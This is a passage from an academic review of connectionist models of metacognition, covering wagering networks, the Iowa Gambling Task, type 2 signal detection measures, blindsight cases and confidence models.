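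| First-order answers correct | Bet of the reader that follows the success rate | Its advantageous wagers | Advantageous wagers of the reader that tells right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | always low | 90% | 80% |
| 30% | always low | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | either | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | always high | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | always high | 90% | 80% |

The reader that follows the success rate falls to chance and then recovers, as the 2007 networks did. It even does better at both ends of the table than the reader that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

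The middle row is the most informative. When *p* is one half, the formula becomes *W* = ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2, so if half of the bets are advantageous, *H* and *F* must be equal. On average, the 2007 readers therefore had no type 2 sensitivity around epoch 40, when knowing the overall success rate could not help them. Their earlier success probably came from betting low while most answers were wrong. They may have learned to discriminate later, but the rise in advantageous wagers doesn't show this, because the answers were also becoming more accurate. And because there were only ten digits to identify, a reader could simply learn which ones the first-order network still got wrong.

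A measure of type 2 sensitivity avoids the problem by comparing confidence after right and wrong answers. One such measure is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. When the bet is either high or low, the area equals ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2 regardless of *p*. The two readers in the table would score 0.5 and 0.8 in every row.

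### The Iowa Gambling Task simulation

Pasquali and colleagues trained two sets of 15 networks on a simplified version of the card game. The first-order network chose one of four decks and learned from the result. The second-order network learned to bet high when the chosen card won and low when it lost. Both networks learned during the game, whereas in the grammar simulation the second-order network had finished learning before the task began.

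The experimenters gave the second-order network a low learning rate in one set of networks, called "Low Consciousness", and a high rate in the other, called "High Consciousness". The first-order network was the same in both. With the low rate, good betting lagged behind good deck choice, as it had in players who were not questioned about the game. With the high rate, betting followed deck choice closely, as it had in players who answered detailed questions. The networks resemble the players more in the order of events than in their timing, since the networks' progress is measured in epochs and the players' in cards.

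Betting on a card is also different from judging the choice of deck. In the traditional version of the game, one of the bad decks pays $100 on every card but takes back $1,250 on one card in ten, so a player comes out ahead on nine of every ten cards but loses $250 over the ten. A reader that learned only from wins and losses would bet high on this deck and usually be right, even though choosing the deck was a mistake. The simplified game gave each deck its own chances of a reward and a penalty, so it may not have included a deck like this.

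### Learning rate as a stand-in for awareness

The detailed questions had improved people's bets but not their choice of decks, so Pasquali and colleagues changed only the learning rate of the reader, the second-order network. Their simulation shows that betting can lag even when the first-order hidden units already contain the information needed to bet well, because the reader is slow to learn to use it.

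However, the simulation assumes most of what it would need to explain. A network that is slow to learn how to bet will improve its bets late, whatever awareness is. The human result comes from asking people questions, and nothing in the model explains why a question about average winnings should make a player learn more from each card. As Pasquali and colleagues themselves suggested in 2009, the questions may have given players clues about how to bet. A clue would give players extra information rather than make them learn faster from the same information. Runs of bad luck might separate the two explanations, because a higher learning rate should make players quicker to bet low after a few unlucky cards from a good deck, and a useful clue should not.

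With the learning rate of 10⁻⁷ used in 2007, the standard rule could change the weight of a connection to a betting unit by only about 0.00003 over 200 passes through the ten digits, so the second-order network would hardly learn to bet. Yet Cleeremans and colleagues report that betting error rose over the first 40 epochs in both conditions. If they used the standard rule, the second-order network's bets at this learning rate must have changed mainly because the first-order network's hidden patterns were changing.

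Some delay would be sensible even for a fully aware player, because choosing a deck only requires her to judge which one is best, while betting high requires her to judge that it will win more often than it loses. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues (2012), in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making*, examined the delay in a version of the game where they told players the odds, but not which deck had which odds. In the simpler of their two games, one deck won on 80% of cards and the other three on 30%. They also told players to bet $25 while exploring and $50 once they noticed which deck was good. After players made six to eight choices in a row from a good deck, the game reassigned the odds and they had to start again.

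Before seeing any cards, a player has a 42.5% chance of winning with any deck, so she should bet low. After one win with a deck, the chance that it will win again is about 54%, so a player who cares only about expected winnings should already bet high on it.

The players were slower than this. They started choosing good decks before they started betting high, even though they knew the structure of the game. Wang and colleagues also measured how much each player disliked risk, using gambles with visible odds, and added this to a model of an ideal learner. Dislike of risk accounted for part of the delay, but the players still bet high much less often than the model predicted. A learning rate does not capture this dislike. A player may know that a deck is good and still prefer the smaller stake, whereas the network bets high whenever the high-bet unit is even slightly more active.

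More recent evidence raises doubts about the delay itself. Zapata, Comay and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025), replaced the bets with confidence ratings from 1 to 4 and measured metacognitive sensitivity as the area under the type 2 ROC curve for each block of 20 cards. In an online study of 44 people and a laboratory study of 47, players with higher sensitivity chose better decks in nearly every block. Very few chose well without being able to tell their good choices from their bad ones. Zapata and colleagues conclude that awareness is necessary for good performance.

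That conclusion seems too strong. On average, the players never chose good decks more often than chance in either study, so there was little good performance that could have preceded awareness. The two scores are also closely related, because Zapata and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it came from a good deck. Someone who likes the good decks will choose them more often and probably feel surer when she does, which raises both scores even if she has no view about her own judgement. The first block of the laboratory study fits this explanation, since players favoured the bad decks and were, if anything, more confident when they chose them.

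### Whether the reader represents accuracy

Pasquali and colleagues deny that the reader's metarepresentations are attitude-explicit. In their view, attitude-explicit knowledge requires causal independence, but the reader forms its metarepresentations from the first-order hidden units, in a way specific to the first-order task, so they lie inside the first-order causal chain. As they put it, "accuracy is not represented". The knowledge remains in the system without becoming knowledge for the system, so they treat these bets as an objective measure.

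An obvious objection is that the reader learns to do exactly this. Suppose a certain hidden-unit pattern leads to a successful choice with probability *p*, and let *z* be the activity of the high-bet unit. The unit's target is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so its average squared error is

*p*(1 − *z*)² + (1 − *p*)*z*².

This is smallest when *z* = *p*. If the pattern leads to success seven times out of ten, training moves the high-bet unit towards 0.7 and the low-bet unit towards 0.3. A fully trained reader would therefore bet high whenever success is more likely than failure, which maximises expected winnings. The high-bet unit's activity would estimate how likely the first-order network is to succeed, and the system would use that estimate to decide what to do. This seems to be enough for it to represent accuracy.

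Some of what the three psychologists write supports the objection. Cleeremans and colleagues say that the 2007 reader has to distinguish "correct" from "wrong" internal states. The 2010 paper says that the reader's betting varies with the first-order network's "content and accuracy", but denies a few pages later that accuracy is represented.

They also changed their minds about causal independence. In 2007 they described a second-order network that reads hidden units, and said it was wholly independent of the first-order causal chain. In 2010 they placed the same kind of network inside that chain. Disconnecting this network would not change any deck choices, just as disconnecting the comparator would not change where the blindsight network locates a stimulus. By that test, both are outside the chain. The network that reads hidden units is dependent in the sense that it had to learn its re-description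 from first-order patterns, but it can still estimate accuracy.

A better defence of their view would be that the reader in the card game learns about the decks rather than about itself, but this doesn't work for the digit network. In the card game, whether a card wins depends on its deck, so a high-bet unit at 0.7 might mean only "this deck wins 70% of the time", which is knowledge about the world. In the digit network, a high bet on an 8 is right only if the first-order network currently answers "8", so the reader has to predict the network's own success. The two readers have essentially the same design, which suggests that what a reader represents depends more on the task that trained it than on its place in the causal chain.

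The reader learns only what the hidden patterns of one first-order network mean for one task, and it would have to start again with another. This lack of generality doesn't stop it from monitoring the network it has learned to read.

An estimate of accuracy also falls short of a full attitude. Cleeremans and colleagues proposed in 2007 that metarepresentations may indicate whether a person knows, hopes, fears or regrets something, and they accepted that the metarepresentations in their networks had a more limited role. A betting unit can distinguish a safe answer from a risky one, but neither it nor the comparator could distinguish guessing that the library closes early on Thursday from hoping that it does.

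## What is learned and what is built in

Pasquali and colleagues call the comparator's metarepresentations unsupervised and the hidden-unit reader's supervised. If both networks can estimate accuracy, it is less clear what difference these labels mark. The two designs differ in at least three ways, and a designer could change any one without changing the others.

### Three differences under one pair of labels

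The comparator and the reader differ most obviously in how the metarepresentation forms. The comparator computes differences through fixed connections, while the reader's hidden units respond arbitrarily until they are trained on the results of its bets.

The networks also relate differently to the first-order causal chain, at least if the chain's boundary is defined by which information is used, as Timmermans and colleagues define it. The reader bets using the same hidden-unit activity that leads to the answer, whereas the comparator bets using a pattern of errors that the first-order network doesn't use to answer.

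The comparator and the reader still differ in whether they can bet on a new task without more training. In the grammar simulation the comparator could, at least for new patterns in the same format, but the reader would have to be trained again from scratch.

The first three designs in the table are published networks, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Design | Training forms the metarepresentation | The bet uses different information from the answer | Can bet on a new task |
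|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator, blindsight simulation | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Comparator, grammar simulation | No | Yes | Yes, in the same format |
| Hidden-unit reader | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden-unit reader trained on many tasks | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Comparator that learns what to compare | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Fixed margin between the two most active outputs | No | No | Probably |

The grammar comparator and the hidden-unit reader differ in all three columns, and they also performed different tasks. If one is a better model of human self-monitoring, the simulations can't show which difference makes it better.

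A reader trained on many tasks would need hidden units that keep their meaning from one task to the next. In the grammar simulation, a reader would have failed after the first-order connections were reset, because the hidden units would no longer respond to the same things. The comparator still worked because the third input unit and the third output unit still stood for the same item. Training a single first-order network on many tasks in turn could give a reader a similar advantage. The reader might then learn signs of error that the tasks share, such as weak activity or a blend of two familiar patterns.

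A comparator could also learn what to compare. Its connections from the input and output units would start at random strengths, and the results of bets would adjust them. If they ended up at +1 and −1, the network would compute the same differences as the built-in version and place the same bets. Pasquali and colleagues would presumably have to call it causally independent, even though it learned everything through a secondary task.

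The last design in the table needs no training to form its metarepresentation, and it uses the same outputs that determine the answer. In the four-position example of the comparator, the two most active outputs were 0.7 and 0.1 on the trial with the right answer, a margin of 0.6. On the trial with the wrong answer, they were 0.6 and 0.3, a margin of 0.3. The comparator wrongly bet high on the mirror-image error, which also has a margin of 0.3. But the margin can also be large when the answer is wrong. If the output is 0.9 in the wrong position and 0.1 everywhere else, the margin is 0.8, while a comparator would still register large differences between the output and the input.

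Pasquali and colleagues say that the automatic comparison and the preliminary training together allow the second-order network to stand outside the causal chain. But they also call their blindsight comparator causally independent, and it had no preliminary training on other material. The grammar comparator could bet on new strings because its betting connections had been trained on random patterns, with the right bet supplied for each. So the part of the network that most resembles a person's general ability to judge her own answers was trained with supervision.

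### How far the comparator is unsupervised

The comparison would be better described as "built in" than "unsupervised", because unsupervised learning is still learning and the comparator's connections never change. Pasquali and colleagues use "unsupervised" to mean "not driven by feedback", which is true of the comparison but also of any fixed connection.

The comparison also needs a target, which for the autoassociator is its own input. In their discussion, Pasquali and colleagues describe comparators more generally, as measuring the gap between a network's prediction and the input "(or target)" it received. Whether the comparator uses the input or a separate target matters a great deal for self-monitoring. Suppose a network has to name a digit from the seven segments of a watch display. No input unit matches any output unit, so the comparator can't subtract one from the other. Someone would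 have to supply the correct name as a target, so the comparator couldn't judge answers in a test without feedback.

A simple subtraction may be enough for metarepresentation. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012) argues that signals registering the difference between expected and received reward are metarepresentations, contrary to the common assumption that metarepresentation is particularly sophisticated. However, a reward prediction error can't form until the reward arrives or fails to arrive, while the autoassociator's differences are there before anyone marks the answer. If Shea is right, his conclusion would support calling those differences metarepresentations, but it wouldn't make a comparator useful where the target is missing.

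The betting connections were trained with the same kind of feedback in both designs. With only two possible bets, a lost high bet also shows that a low bet would have been right, so learning from whether a card won is equivalent to learning from labels of "correct" and "incorrect", even though it may look more like reinforcement. The word "unsupervised" therefore applies only to a step in one of the designs that involves no learning.

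### Representing accuracy and reporting it

In a well-trained autoassociator, the sum of the absolute differences between input and output on a trial will usually be larger after a wrong answer than after a right one, even before the network has been given a betting task. A system that has never had a secondary task can therefore contain information about its own accuracy, which partly answers the question of whether self-monitoring has to be learned through such a task.

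Perhaps differences represent something only if some part of the system uses them, but the system could use them for something other than betting. A designer could connect *D* to a mechanism that takes a second look at the stimulus whenever *D* is large. The system would then act on information about its accuracy without having learned any task about its own performance.

Reporting accuracy as a high or low bet requires something more, because the system needs a threshold. Suppose the first-order network is right on a share *p* of trials, and let *c*(*D*) and *w*(*D*) be how common a given value of *D* is among right and wrong answers. Someone who wants to maximise expected winnings should bet high when

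*p* × *c*(*D*) > (1 − *p*) × *w*(*D*).

Suppose a certain value of *D* is six times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If the network is right 80% of the time, the odds that an answer with this value is right are 0.8 to 1.2, so the network should bet low. If it is right 90% of the time, the odds are 0.9 to 0.6, so it should bet high. The correct bet for the same value of *D* therefore depends on the network's overall accuracy, which it can't determine from a single trial.

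The threshold therefore has to reflect how often the network is right and how large its differences usually are when it is right. A secondary task can provide this information, but so can ordinary feedback on the main task. A student who gets her exams back learns roughly how often she is right when she feels unsure, even if she never bets on an answer. A designer, or evolution, could also set a reasonable threshold in advance for familiar conditions. So a system can represent and report its accuracy without a secondary task, but reporting it well in changing conditions will usually require some experience of results.

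### An encoder that learns without outside labels

In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues built a network whose metarepresentation was neither built in nor trained through bets. Its first-order network learned to name digits, with 20 input units for the shape, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. After each digit, the experimenters copied the activity of the five hidden units to a second-order network, the encoder. The encoder had to reproduce the state of the entire first-order network, so it had 35 output units (20 + 5 + 10). It had 10 hidden units in one version and 5 in the other.

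The encoder's targets were the activities of the first-order network, which were available on every trial. It was given no labels for which digit was shown or whether the first-order answer was right. It still had a training objective, since the learning rule reduced the gap between its output and the first-order activities. Machine-learning researchers now usually call such training self-supervised, because the targets come from the data itself.

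Cleeremans and colleagues trained five networks of each version for 1,000 epochs. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, so each weight change carried over most of the previous one. They measured error as a proportion of its value before training. At first, the first-order network's error fell faster. The encoder overtook it after 50 to 100 epochs, when the first-order network's error was still about 0.40 of its starting value. The gap then narrowed, and the first-order network eventually regained its lead over the encoder with five hidden units.

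Their explanation is that the encoder can't learn much while the first-order hidden patterns keep shifting. Once these patterns settle, the encoder can extract information about the first-order network's overall state, which that network cannot do for itself. This fits their wider view that a representation has to become strong, stable and distinctive before a system can re-describe it.

The crossing of the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks had different tasks and each score is relative to that network's own starting error. The first-order network had to name the digits correctly, while the encoder only had to reproduce the names that network produced, so it could do very well even if every name was wrong. The encoder also received five of its 35 targets directly as input, and those five activities fully determine the ten first-order outputs.

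For the same reason, the encoder doesn't represent accuracy. Suppose the first-order network responds to an 8 with "3". A perfect encoder would reproduce both the shape of the 8 and the answer "3". Anyone who knows the digits could spot the mistake, but the encoder has never learned which names belong to which shapes, and its training doesn't reward it for marking a mismatch. At most, it makes the content of the first-order state explicit, without any attitude towards it.

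Whether the encoder has metarepresentations depends on the definition. Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, notes that every hidden layer re-describes its input in some sense, so re-description alone is a weak criterion. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stricter one. If neuron A drives neuron B, B may represent A's activity, but representing the relationship between them takes a third neuron, C. By this standard, the comparator has a stronger claim to metarepresentation than the encoder, because each comparator unit represents the relationship between an input and an output. The encoder reproduces both but may not have a unit that represents how they relate.

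The encoder shows that a network can learn about its own states without betting on them. It might also learn something about its reliability if a fixed comparator subtracted the encoder's reconstruction from the actual first-order state. The difference would tend to be large when the first-order network was in an unfamiliar state, which is often when it makes mistakes. This design would need no labels for the second-order network, and it could work for digits or card decks, where the input doesn't contain the answer. But it would fail on habitual mistakes. If the first-order network always classified an 8 as a 3, that state would be familiar, so the difference would tend to be small.

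### From a built-in comparison to a learned one

The three psychologists went back and forth on how much of self-monitoring is learned. In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues claimed that metarepresentations are learned "in just the same way as first-order representations" and can therefore become automatic, as first-order skills do. By 2010, Pasquali and colleagues were describing the comparison as "automatic and unsupervised". Here "automatic" meant that the comparator had never needed training, whereas in 2007 it had described a learned process that no longer takes effort, such as reading for a practised adult.

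In the same paper, Pasquali and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of metarepresentation. They conjecture that a child starts with metarepresentations like the reader's, which depend on feedback and serve one task. As she uses her knowledge in more secondary tasks, what she learns about it becomes independent of any one of them. In the end it may serve as a comparator that evaluates the brain's signals immediately. Learning never quite stops, but the adjustments become tiny in adults. Pasquali and colleagues call this development "most probable", and say that freezing the second-order connections in their simulation gave a snapshot of it.

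They did not simulate this development, and it is hard to see how their reader could develop this way. More practice might make the reader more general, but it has no connections from the input or output units, so it can't learn to compare them. The conjecture would need a second-order network with access to the whole first-order network. The general design that Timmermans and colleagues draw has this access, but neither of their specific designs has connections from all three first-order layers. Freezing the betting connections may represent the end of a period of learning, but it is only a partial snapshot, because the subtraction was the same at the beginning of that period as at the end.

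One could test the conjecture by training a second-order network with full access on one task after another, then measuring its bets on a new task before it receives any feedback. If the conjecture is right, type 2 sensitivity on the new task should increase with the number of earlier tasks. To find out whether the network had become a comparator, one could change only the input activities that reach the second-order network. Its bets would change if it were a comparator, but not if it still relied on hidden units.

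Some evidence from children suggests that re-description doesn't need feedback. Karmiloff-Smith observed that children often master a task, then make more errors, and then recover. For example, the French phrase "un camion" can mean "a truck" or "one truck". Children who have used it correctly begin to say the ungrammatical "un de camion" to distinguish the two meanings. In their account of her theory, Cleeremans and colleagues present such errors as signs that a child is reorganising knowledge that already works. If so, something other than failure on the task prompts the change. But the child is learning to represent a distinction in her language, which is quite different from learning to judge whether she is right.

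In 2012, Timmermans and colleagues again made learning central. They propose that re-description goes on continuously and unconsciously, as the brain learns to predict how activity in one region will affect activity in another. In one of their examples, the supplementary motor area is active before the primary motor cortex when a person acts. The connection between the two regions makes this happen, but the brain doesn't yet represent that one leads to the other. It can learn to do so through prediction, and because the later activity provides the target, no teacher has to supply labels.

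Timmermans and colleagues say that their simulations attempt to capture this mechanism, but they accept that the brain's continuous prediction of its own activity would require a different kind of network, with feedback connections and responses that unfold over time. The encoder seems closer to such prediction than the comparator, because it learned to reproduce the output from the hidden activity, whereas the comparator learns no predictions. The 2020 paper tries to explain the familiar experience in which a person knows that she knows an answer before she can produce it. A second-order network could predict success this early if it read the hidden units, as the encoder and the betting reader both do, but the comparator could not, because it needs the output for its subtraction.

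The human evidence cited for learned re-description is indirect. In some experiments, practice helped people perceive masked images. In others, unpleasant experiences taught people to distinguish smells that they had been unable to tell apart. Learning changed what these people could perceive, but it may have done so by improving the first-order representations while whatever monitors them stayed the same.

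In a rival account, explicit knowledge depends on occasional surprises rather than continuous re-description. Peter Frensch, Hilde Haider and their colleagues proposed that people who have learned something implicitly may notice an unexpected change in their own behaviour, such as responding sooner than usual, and search for the reason. The review *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* contrasts this account with Cleeremans's and finds that they agree about how implicit learning works. The surprise account would still need some comparison between expected and actual performance, but the comparison would only start the search that produces explicit knowledge.

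### The radical plasticity thesis

Cleeremans's commitment to learning comes from his theory of consciousness, called the radical plasticity thesis. In its 2007 version, a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. Cleeremans (2011) summarises the idea by describing the conscious mind as the brain's implicit theory about itself. In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues also required that the system do this learning by itself over its development, and that it care about what happens to it. On this view, a camera that records a patch of red has no experience, partly because no colour matters to it. They said no artificial system of the time could meet these conditions.

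A built-in comparator fits this thesis awkwardly. Pasquali and colleagues present their simulations as broadly supporting it, yet the comparator, which they regard as essential for subjectivity, learns nothing. They could reply that the system as a whole learns about its representations when it learns what the differences mean for its bets. But it learns this from "correct" and "incorrect" labels, so the learning that satisfies the thesis would be supervised.

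The 2007 paper allows that representations may acquire their role through "learning, adaptation, and evolution", and an inherited comparator might count as something the species has learned. That would be a reasonable view of the brain, but accepting it would mean giving up the requirement that each system learn about itself over its own development.

Two networks could have identical connections even if one acquired them through training and an engineer set the other's by hand. They would give the same answers and place the same bets, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. If self-monitoring is a capacity to judge one's own performance, both have it to the same degree. Under the radical plasticity thesis, however, only the trained network would meet the condition about learning. A comparator can therefore be a good model of self-monitoring even if it is a poor model of a mind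 that learns to be conscious.

In the 2020 restatement, Cleeremans and colleagues call consciousness "something that the brain learns to do" and attribute it to "broadly unsupervised learning mechanisms". Here "unsupervised" has something close to its usual meaning and no longer refers to a fixed comparison, because the brain they describe learns by predicting its own activity, the effects of its actions and the behaviour of other people. They also write that further analysis and experiment are needed to settle whether a metarepresentation has to be causally independent of the first-order system, which the 2010 argument took for granted.

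## Whether confidence uses the same information as the decision

Pasquali and colleagues claimed in 2010 that a system can represent the accuracy of its answers only from outside the processing that produces them. Experiments with people can address a related question, whether confidence comes from the same internal signal as the answer. If it does, confidence can't be informative when that signal is useless. So if a person answers at chance but can still tell her right answers from her wrong ones, her confidence must draw on something else. The test needs a measure of how closely confidence follows accuracy that doesn't depend on how readily she reports being confident.

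### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, a person decides by comparing a noisy signal with a cut-off called the criterion. Suppose a viewer has to say whether a faint light was present. Her visual system produces a signal whose strength varies from trial to trial, even when nothing on the screen changes. The signal is stronger on average when the light is there, but the two ranges overlap. She answers "yes" whenever it exceeds her criterion. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Two viewers with the same sensitivity can answer "yes" at very different rates if their criteria differ.

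Let *H* be the share of trials with a light on which she says "yes", and *F* the share of trials without one. Let *z* convert a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then her sensitivity and criterion are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

If she says "yes" to 84% of the lights and 16% of the blanks, *d*′ is about 2 and *c* is 0. If she becomes more cautious and says "yes" to 50% of the lights and 2% of the blanks, *d*′ is still about 2, but *c* rises to about 1.

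The same formulas work for bets if *H* is the share of right answers that get a high bet and *F* is the share of wrong answers that do. In that case, *d*′ measures type 2 sensitivity, and *c* measures reluctance to bet high. This is an approximation because it assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one after right answers and one after wrong ones.

### What moved in the simulations

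The table applies these formulas to the wagers made by the people and networks in the blindsight and grammar experiments. The last column gives the share of advantageous wagers that each would have made by always betting high, which equals the share of right answers.

| Condition | Type 2 sensitivity | Type 2 criterion | Advantageous wagers | Advantageous wagers if always betting high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
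| GY, weak stimuli | −0.25 | 0.86 | 32% | 74% |
| GY, strong stimuli | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% | 90% |
| Blindsight networks, noise added | 0.99 | 0.83 | 48.5% | 78.5% |
| Blindsight networks, no noise added | 1.09 | 0.21 | 66% | 80% |
| People, rules not explained | 0.30 | 0.28 | 49% | 80.5% |
| People, rules explained | 1.20 | 0.00 | 73% | 73% |
| Grammar networks, short training | 0.53 | 0.25 | 56% | 72% |
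| Grammar networks, long training | 1.05 | 0.15 | 65% | 98% |

Noise hardly affected how well the blindsight networks told right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity was 1.09 without noise and 0.99 with it). It mainly raised their criterion for betting high. In the noisy condition, restoring only the criterion to its noise-free value would have raised advantageous wagers from 48.5% to about 64%, while restoring only the sensitivity would have raised them to about 50%.

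GY's bets changed in a different way. His type 2 sensitivity rose from slightly below zero with weak stimuli to 1.68 with strong stimuli. The change in his criterion alone would have raised his advantageous wagers from 32% to about 45%, while the change in sensitivity alone would have raised them to about 61%. The simulation therefore reproduces his poor betting, but for a different reason.

In the noisy condition, the networks' bets carried information about their accuracy. The networks bet high on only 31% of trials. Random bets at that rate would have been advantageous on about 39% of trials, but the networks' bets were advantageous on 48.5%. Pasquali and colleagues describe this wagering as "at chance level" because 48.5% is close to half, but half is the wrong comparison for networks that bet high at that rate.

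The last column shows that self-monitoring contributes little to the number of advantageous wagers. Without added noise, the networks bet low on 45% of trials and wagered advantageously on 66%. Always betting high would have been advantageous on 80% of trials, because 80% of their answers were correct. At that accuracy and a type 2 sensitivity of 1.09, the best criterion would be about −1.27. The networks would then bet low on only 7% of trials and wager advantageously on about 82%, two percentage points more than by always betting high.

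In the grammar experiment, people's type 2 sensitivity rose from 0.30 to 1.20 after they heard the rules. The networks' sensitivity rose from 0.53 to 1.05 with longer training, though the 1.05 is not very reliable because there were so few errors.

### Graded reports in blindsight

Timmermans and colleagues defend the networks' caution by citing *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008), which Cleeremans co-wrote. Its patient, GR, was a 31-year-old woman who had lost vision in the upper right of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. On each trial, she identified a shape as a triangle, circle or square and reported whether she had seen it.

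In 33 trials in her blind area, GR said "seen" seven times and was right on six. She said "not seen" 26 times and was right on 12 (46%, where chance is 33%). The link between her reports and her accuracy was not statistically significant, so the result looked like ordinary blindsight.

Overgaard and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no report with four levels: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". With this scale, GR's reports predicted her accuracy in the blind area about as well as in the intact one. When they counted only "clear image" as seen, the results resembled her earlier yes-or-no reports. When they also counted "almost clear image", the link with accuracy was strong (*p* = 0.0004). They concluded that GR had conscious but severely degraded vision, and had set her threshold for saying "seen" too high.

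The yes-or-no reports already suggested this. They give a type 2 sensitivity of about 1.07 and a criterion of about 0.97, close to the figures for the networks with noise. But these estimates come from only 33 trials, and if GR had said "seen" on one more wrong answer, the sensitivity would have fallen to about 0.68. The difference between the two scales may therefore be smaller than the significance tests suggest.

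GR also had many practice sessions with the four-level scale, and she used it after the yes-or-no test. The label "almost clear image" meant "I think I know what was shown", so choosing it partly meant judging her own answer. This complicates the comparison with GY, whose bets concerned confidence rather than how clearly he saw. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, people were sometimes confident without seeing anything but hardly ever saw something without being confident, and their confidence predicted their accuracy better than visibility did. GR's reports cannot show what GY would have done with more than two stakes.

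Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested another patient, SL, whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed. They too found that the results depended on the measure. Most or all blindsight patients have reported some vague experience of the stimuli, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*.

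Still, some findings are hard to explain as weak normal vision. With certain stimuli, patients do better in the blind field than in the intact one. The review *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* also cites a task in which performance in the blind field got worse as contrast increased, unlike in normal vision. A strict criterion may explain why some patients deny seeing, but it doesn't explain these differences in performance.

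Researchers can also avoid the criterion by using interval betting, in which a viewer makes two judgements and bets on the one she trusts more. She never has to decide how sure she must be to call herself confident. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports that healthy viewers who judged facial emotions in this way showed no sign of blindsight. This suggests that experimenters can easily mistake caution for unawareness, though it doesn't settle the question for patients with brain damage.

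### One signal or two

*The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2016) compares three kinds of model that differ in what information confidence is based on. In a single-channel model, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence. If a viewer answers "right" when the signal is above zero, a signal of 1.5 gives her more confidence than one of 0.5. In a dual-channel model, separate signals from the stimulus determine the answer and the confidence. In a hierarchical model, a later stage bases confidence on the signal that determined the answer, usually after some of the information has been lost.

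Maniscalco and Lau tested the models by replicating an experiment on "relative blindsight", in which healthy people discriminate stimuli equally well in two conditions but report less awareness in one. Hierarchical models performed best when compared on both fit and complexity.

Pasquali and colleagues favour separate channels for confidence and the decision. In their view, ordinary signal detection models base confidence on the strength of a signal, while the comparator bases it on how well the output agrees with the input. They argue that this arrangement is more flexible and transfers better to new tasks.

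Timmermans and colleagues classify the hidden-unit reader as hierarchical because it receives input only after the first-order network has processed the stimulus. They call the comparator a hybrid because it has its own information, as in a dual-channel model, but still depends on the first-order network's output.

They object that signal detection models describe criteria without explaining where those criteria come from, whereas their networks learn both representations and criteria. That gives the networks an explanatory advantage, although the criteria they learned were poor for betting.

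### Two correlated samples

In *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, Fleming and Daw propose a more general model in which people judge their own answers as they would judge someone else's. Suppose one person says whether dots are moving left or right, and another watches the same dots and estimates whether the first person was correct. The second person doesn't know what evidence the first had, but she has her own view of the dots and hears the answer. Fleming and Daw suggest that a single brain can work the same way.

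Let *d* be the true direction, −1 for left and +1 for right. The brain receives a decision sample *u* and a confidence sample *v*, both equal to *d* plus noise. The noise has standard deviation *σᵤ* in the first and *σᵥ* in the second, and the two samples have a correlation of *ρ*. The answer *a* is +1 if *u* is above zero and −1 otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer is right, given the confidence sample and the answer:

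confidence = *P*(*d* = *a* | *v*, *a*), where

*P*(*d* | *v*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *v*) × *P*(*a* | *v*, *d*).

The first factor is what the confidence sample indicates about the stimulus. The second is how likely the decision system was to give this answer if the stimulus was *d*. The part that judges confidence has no access to *u*, so the calculation averages over all its possible values.

Suppose *σᵤ* = *σᵥ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.6, and the person answers "right" while her confidence sample is −1, which favours left. On that sample alone, the probability of right is 12% and of left 88%. Given the same sample, the decision system would have answered "right" with probability 40% if the dots were moving right and 11% if they were moving left. Multiplying the two probabilities for each direction gives about 0.048 for right and 0.093 for left. Her confidence in her answer is therefore 0.048 / (0.048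 + 0.093), or 34%, so she should suspect a mistake.

If her confidence sample were 0, which favours neither direction, her confidence would still be 69%, because the decision system is right 84% of the time and so her answer is itself evidence about the direction. If the sample were +1, her confidence would be 92%.

If the two samples are identical, the model becomes a single-channel model, and confidence can never fall below 50%. Any evidence strong enough to make the person think she was wrong would already have changed her answer. But people often notice their own mistakes within moments. More evidence arriving after the answer could explain this, and so could two samples that can disagree.

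Only the model with two imperfectly correlated samples predicts that the act of answering changes confidence. Siedlecka and colleagues (2016) tested something close to this by asking people to judge whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished their right and wrong decisions better than those who rated it beforehand, as Fleming and Daw had predicted before they knew of the experiment. The predicted difference in average confidence was not significant.

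The comparator fits this model fairly well. The input serves as the confidence sample, and the output shows what the decision system did. The comparator misses faults in the input because they affect both samples and so raise the correlation between them. The hidden-unit reader fits less well because it bets without receiving the answer.

In this model, at the same level of accuracy, a higher correlation between the confidence sample and the decision sample makes errors harder to detect, because the two samples tend to be wrong together.

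If the confidence sample is much less noisy than the decision sample, confidence can even follow accuracy more closely than a single-channel model allows. Researchers detect this with meta-*d*′, the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal single-channel observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Its inventors attributed values above the actual *d*′ to estimation errors or shifting criteria. Fleming and Daw routinely find such values in their pooled data and think some are genuine.

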